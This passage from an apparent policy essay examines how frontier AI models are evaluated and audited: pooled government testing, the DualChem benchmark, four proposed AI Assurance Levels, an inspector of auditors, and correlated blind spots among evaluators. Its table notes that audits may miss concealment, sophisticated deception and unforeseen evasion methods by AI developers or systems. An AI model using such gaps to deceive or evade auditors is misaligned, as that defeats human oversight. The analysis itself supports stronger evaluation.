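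On the other hand, many people can inspect open-source software, and once somebody finds a fault, one correction repairs it for everyone. A fault in one team's private code may never be found. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full records of both the tested model's answers and the grader's judgements. Teams that do this can regrade old answers after someone finds a faulty grader, without needing the model again.

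The network warns that deciding to automate pushes evaluators toward testing what a machine can easily score. Evaluators who shared the same tools could become very good at measuring whether a model finds the flag in a capture-the-flag hacking exercise, and pay too little attention to whether it manipulates people.

### Pooled testing

A developer with no skilled evaluators could send its models to an organization that has them. Governments already evaluate some models. The UK institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The same document announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none.

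The agreement with xAI shows the appeal of pooling. xAI named no outside tester for Grok 4.1, and now government evaluators can examine its models before release. But this doesn't make xAI's own staff better evaluators unless they see how the testers worked. The public may learn nothing either, since in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

These agreements are with large companies. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, made an arrangement that also covers smaller ones. It partnered with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. Developers "of all sizes" would be able to test a model once with Scale and, if they wished, share the results with a network of government institutes. The government would help design the tests without having to pay for its own facilities to run them all.

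The partnership released its first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later (Sehwag, *Introducing DualChem*, 2026). It measures how models handle chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or a weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were typically about 50% accurate, and that the best reached about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it.

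DualChem has some of the advantages hoped for from pooling. Experts compiled its 600 questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, work that few small developers could afford. With that many questions, the margin of error on a score of 50% is only about four points, so the gap between typical and top models is far too large to be due to chance. Scale also keeps the questions private, so developers can't train on them.

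But one benchmark in one field is much less than the general testing service Scale described in 2025. The original announcement suggested mathematics, reasoning and coding, and the government chose chemistry. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the process in any field the government cares about, but he would not give details of other work under the agreement. The arrangement has yet to produce a public test that would show a small developer whether its new model can attack computer networks.

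In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In March CAISI agreed to help the US General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, choose and interpret tests. The two plan to write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can adopt, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The CAISI agreement may do more for skill than the NIST programme, because it helps buyers recognise a developer's poor evaluation.

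### Inspecting the evaluators

Guidance, access and tools don't show whether an evaluator did a particular job well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious plan for checking this. Outside auditors would examine developers as whole companies, and another body would examine the auditors. The audits would combine tests of models with checks of security, records and decision-making.

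Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can be right about the model it examined but still be wrong about the company. For example, an auditor might find the flagship product well controlled and never learn of a more dangerous model that staff use internally. They define four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far each audit can be trusted. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Usual length | Access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
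|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, limited internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, internal documents, interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, long-running concealment |
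| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and records, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

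The levels make results more comparable. "We found no serious problem" is weak evidence after three weeks of queries but much stronger after two years of full access, and a hurried official could see from a label which kind of audit it was. But a level describes the depth of the audit, not the auditors' skill. A poor team could spend months with internal documents, meet the outward conditions for AAL-2 and still miss what a good team would have found in a week.

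The proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their credentials if the work was poor. As a non-profit, it could pay higher salaries than a government agency. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

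A promising method is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If two competent teams often reach different conclusions from the same evidence, either the teams or the methods need improvement. Repeat audits would be expensive and would take skilled people away from first audits. If six developers each had one AAL-2 audit a year at $1 million, repeating two of them would add about $2 million to the $6 million total.

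The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. Its record is only partly encouraging because, according to Brundage and colleagues, its inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-checking among auditors that could miss serious problems.

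These findings show that inspectors can recognise poor audits and that inspection hasn't eliminated them, but not whether audits improved. The number of faults could stay high because auditors learn nothing, because inspectors pick the riskiest audits, or because inspectors become stricter as the work gets better. A fairer test would compare auditors the board inspects with similar ones it doesn't, using a measure the inspectors don't control, such as how often companies later have to correct their accounts.

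The Gujarat experiment offers more direct support. Back-checks were part of the package of changes that made pollution auditors report more truthfully, though the other changes may have caused much of the improvement.

Inspectors also need enough skill to judge the work they inspect. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work to Boeing that the company certified 96% of the parts itself. Brundage and colleagues warn that overseers without technical expertise can become rubber stamps. An AI oversight body would have to recruit from the few dozen organisations it inspects, and every expert it hired would leave one fewer to carry out evaluations.

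### Shared blind spots

All these mechanisms make evaluators more alike, so they may miss the same things. If three evaluators each miss a flaw 30% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. That rises to 30% if their errors coincide completely, which is no better than one evaluator alone.

Real evaluators will fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a small overlap in what they miss greatly increases the share of flaws that they all miss. Suppose all three use a method that can't detect one flaw in ten, and their other errors are independent. Each evaluator still misses 30% of flaws overall, but about 11% of flaws now get past all three, four times as many as before. Hiring more evaluators who use the same method hardly helps, because even ten of them would all miss the 10% of flaws that it can't detect.

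In 2008, for example, thousands of babies in China went to hospital after drinking formula contaminated with melamine. The usual test for protein in milk measured nitrogen, which melamine is rich in. Diluted milk with melamine in it therefore appeared to have enough protein, and more laboratories running the same test would have found nothing wrong.

AI evaluators already have a lot in common. The network's July guide builds on NIST's draft, and NIST said in February that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of NIST's own center. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that independent experts reached the same view. The guide also advises evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the developer's published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty copy of a model. But if the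 developer's elicitation was weak, an evaluator who gets the same low score may not try to elicit a higher one.

Shared errors are often less of a problem in practice than in theory, because they matter only where several evaluators look for the same danger. Suppose each evaluator misses 30% of flaws, independently of the others, and a common method cuts that to 15% but makes them all miss the same flaws. The share of flaws that go undetected then rises from 2.7% to 15% for a developer that uses three evaluators, but falls from 30% to 15% for a developer that uses one.

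Most developers are closer to the second case. Anthropic named only one outside tester for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's list is longer but includes specialists in different risks, so only one or two teams may have examined each risk. While evaluators are this scarce, raising the standard of each probably matters more than preserving the differences between them. This would change if laws or pooled funding made it normal for several teams to test the same model.

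Evaluators can standardize how they count attempts, keep records and close network connections at almost no risk, because variety in these tasks helps nobody. Uniformity is riskier in the search for flaws, where a team with an unusual approach may find what the others can't. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a standard process for audits that leaves auditors free to choose their own measures and ways of eliciting a model's abilities. At AAL-4, their proposal would also require several teams with no shared dependencies, which would rule out a common supplier like Irregular.

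An examiner could plant flaws in models to measure how much evaluators' errors overlap. If two teams each examine 100 flawed models and each misses 30, they would both miss about nine of the same models if their errors were independent. If they both miss 25 of the same models, the second team adds little. Some flaws are hard for every team to find, so the examiner should compare the overlap between teams that use the same tools with the overlap between teams that use different ones. If teams with the same tools share many more misses, developers have a reason to pay for teams with different tools. Otherwise, they can hire the two best teams, however similar they are.
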